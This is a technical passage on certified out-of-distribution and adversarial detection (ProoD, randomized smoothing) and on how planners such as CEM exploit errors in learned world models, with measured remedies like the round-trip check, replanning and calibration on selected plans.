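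The intervals widen with every layer, so they say little about deep networks. Meinke and colleagues avoid this with a method called ProoD, which computes intervals only for a small second network. This network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is in-distribution. With $K$ classes and an ordinary classifier $p_c$, the combined prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_c(y\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

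Since $p_c$ is at most 1, an upper limit on $q$ also limits the confidence. If there are ten classes and no permitted change can raise $q$ above 0.2, the confidence cannot exceed $0.2+0.8/10=0.28$, whatever the attacker does to the classifier.

ProoD kept the usual 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.983 without an attack and provably at least 0.533 for changes of up to about 2.5 brightness levels. The best attack reduced it to 0.541, so the guarantee is at most 0.008 below the true worst case. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the guaranteed value was only 0.197. The proof also doesn't cover altered familiar images, and Meinke and colleagues could not give a useful bound on the share of altered unfamiliar images that pass a 95% threshold, which matters more for an alarm than a guaranteed AUROC does.

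Interval bounds could also certify an energy score. If no allowed change to the input can raise any of ten logits above 2, the energy can't fall below $-2-\log 10$, or about −4.3. But for a deep classifier, the bounds on the logits would usually be too loose to be useful.

Randomized smoothing, which works with any architecture, averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged confidence changes by at most about $0.8/\sigma$ per unit of distance. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Because confidence also lies between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if $\sigma$ exceeds 1.39, and that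 much noise would obscure the image. In practice, these certificates cover much smaller changes. They also apply only to the averaged classifier, and they hold with high probability rather than certainty because the average is estimated from a finite sample.

Certificates can rule out either missed attacks or false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a system that is guaranteed to refuse every adversarial input within the permitted limit, though it also refuses some clean inputs. An earlier framework guarantees that every flagged input is adversarial, but it misses some attacks.

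### Why the lowest energy is often wrong

A planner can encounter the same errors without an attacker. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally bad plans whose true energy is 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate is about −3.2 on average. The planner chooses the plan with that estimate only because the model underestimates its energy the most.

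Suppose there is also one good plan, with a true energy of −2 and the same kind of error, and an alarm that has a 1% chance of missing each bad plan.

| Number of bad plans | Average lowest estimate among them | Chance that the good plan has the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one bad plan passes the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | 66% | 10% |
| 100 | −2.5 | 32% | 63% |
| 1,000 | −3.2 | 12% | 99.996% |

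A larger search helps only if it finds enough better plans to outweigh this effect. In practice, similar plans tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 plans give fewer than 1,000 independent errors. But most planners use their first results to decide where to search next, which can lead them toward regions where the model is badly wrong.

Selection also breaks exchangeability, on which conformal bounds depend. Suppose an engineer records the energies of 99 randomly drawn bad plans and accepts a new plan only if its energy is lower than all of them. Another randomly drawn bad plan has a 1% chance of passing. If a planner instead draws 1,000 bad plans from the same source and proposes the one with the lowest energy, the chance rises to 1,000/1,099, or 91%, because the proposed plan passes whenever the lowest of all 1,099 energies is one of the planner's.

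The engineer could divide the permitted error rate among the 1,000 candidates, as for the 1,000 steps of a robot's run, but a 5% limit would again require at least 19,999 calibration examples, which here must be bad plans. Even this bound fails if the planner adapts its candidates to earlier scores, because the candidates then no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration plans.

### Planners that exploit world models

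A planner that uses a JEPA typically searches for actions that minimize an energy, the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of a goal image. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared this predicted distance with the true distance in a simulator. When gradient descent optimized the actions in a maze task, the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones similar to them, showed almost no gap between the two distances.

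CEM is not always so robust. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed CEM's plan after every round of search. On the same maze task, further rounds never made CEM fail a problem it had already solved. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance kept falling.

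In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because a problem counts as solved if any intermediate plan happened to succeed. The success rate itself fell much less on two other tasks, from 68% to 64% and from 80% to 77%.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, but CEM found plans that exploited the mistake. After 10 rounds of CEM, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44% did.

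OOD scores computed from the predicted latents could not identify the failed plans. On Wall, the distance to the nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.47, and the best of several other scores reached 0.56. The planner had searched for plans whose predicted endings were close to the goal, so those endings resembled the training data whether or not the plan would work.

### Limiting and correcting the search

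The table compares remedies on Wall, with the robot executing a single plan.

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty on disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model fine-tuned on corrected positions | 82% |

Limiting the actions lowered success on two other tasks. On one of them, moving a cube with a robot arm, CEM lost as many of its solved problems as before, because the failed plans combined ordinary actions in ways that misled the model. Stopping early requires test problems for choosing the round at which to stop. The disagreement penalty may have been weaker because all five predictors learned from the same faulty data.

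Tian and colleagues propose the round-trip check, which uses a small network to estimate the sum of the actions between two successive predicted latents. If the planned actions add up to 6 and the network estimates 3, the squared difference of 9 counts against the plan. The network estimates only the sum because many different action sequences lead to the same state. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It gave no significant benefit to the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success on the maze task fell from 100% to 92%.

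The planner also minimizes any penalty added to its objective. With the check, success on Wall fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60. This suggests that a longer search can find plans that exploit errors in both the world model and the check, although success didn't fall this way on the other two tasks.

Another remedy is to train the world model on latents and actions perturbed slightly to increase its error, which requires no simulator. Agrawal and colleagues found that gradient-based planning then matched or outperformed the cross-entropy method (CEM) in a tenth of the time. Training on the planner's own proposals, with a simulator supplying the true outcomes, did not improve gradient-based planning.

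Replanning every few actions also limits the damage, because the robot observes what really happened. On Wall, CEM succeeded in 88% of cases when it could plan a second time and each search stopped after ten rounds. Wang and colleagues point out that replanning with an inaccurate frozen model keeps optimizing the wrong objective, so AdaJEPA updates the model between plans. Neither approach helps if the first few actions cause irreversible harm.

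To restore a conformal bound, the engineer has to calibrate on plans chosen the same way as those the robot will use. For each calibration problem, the engineer runs the complete search, executes the chosen plan in a simulator and records the plan's score if it fails. If new problems are exchangeable with the calibration problems, a threshold set on the failed plans' scores limits the share of failing plans that the alarm misses.

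The engineer has to calibrate again whenever the search changes. On Wall, 44% of CEM's plans failed after 11 rounds and 72% after 60, with the same world model and problems.
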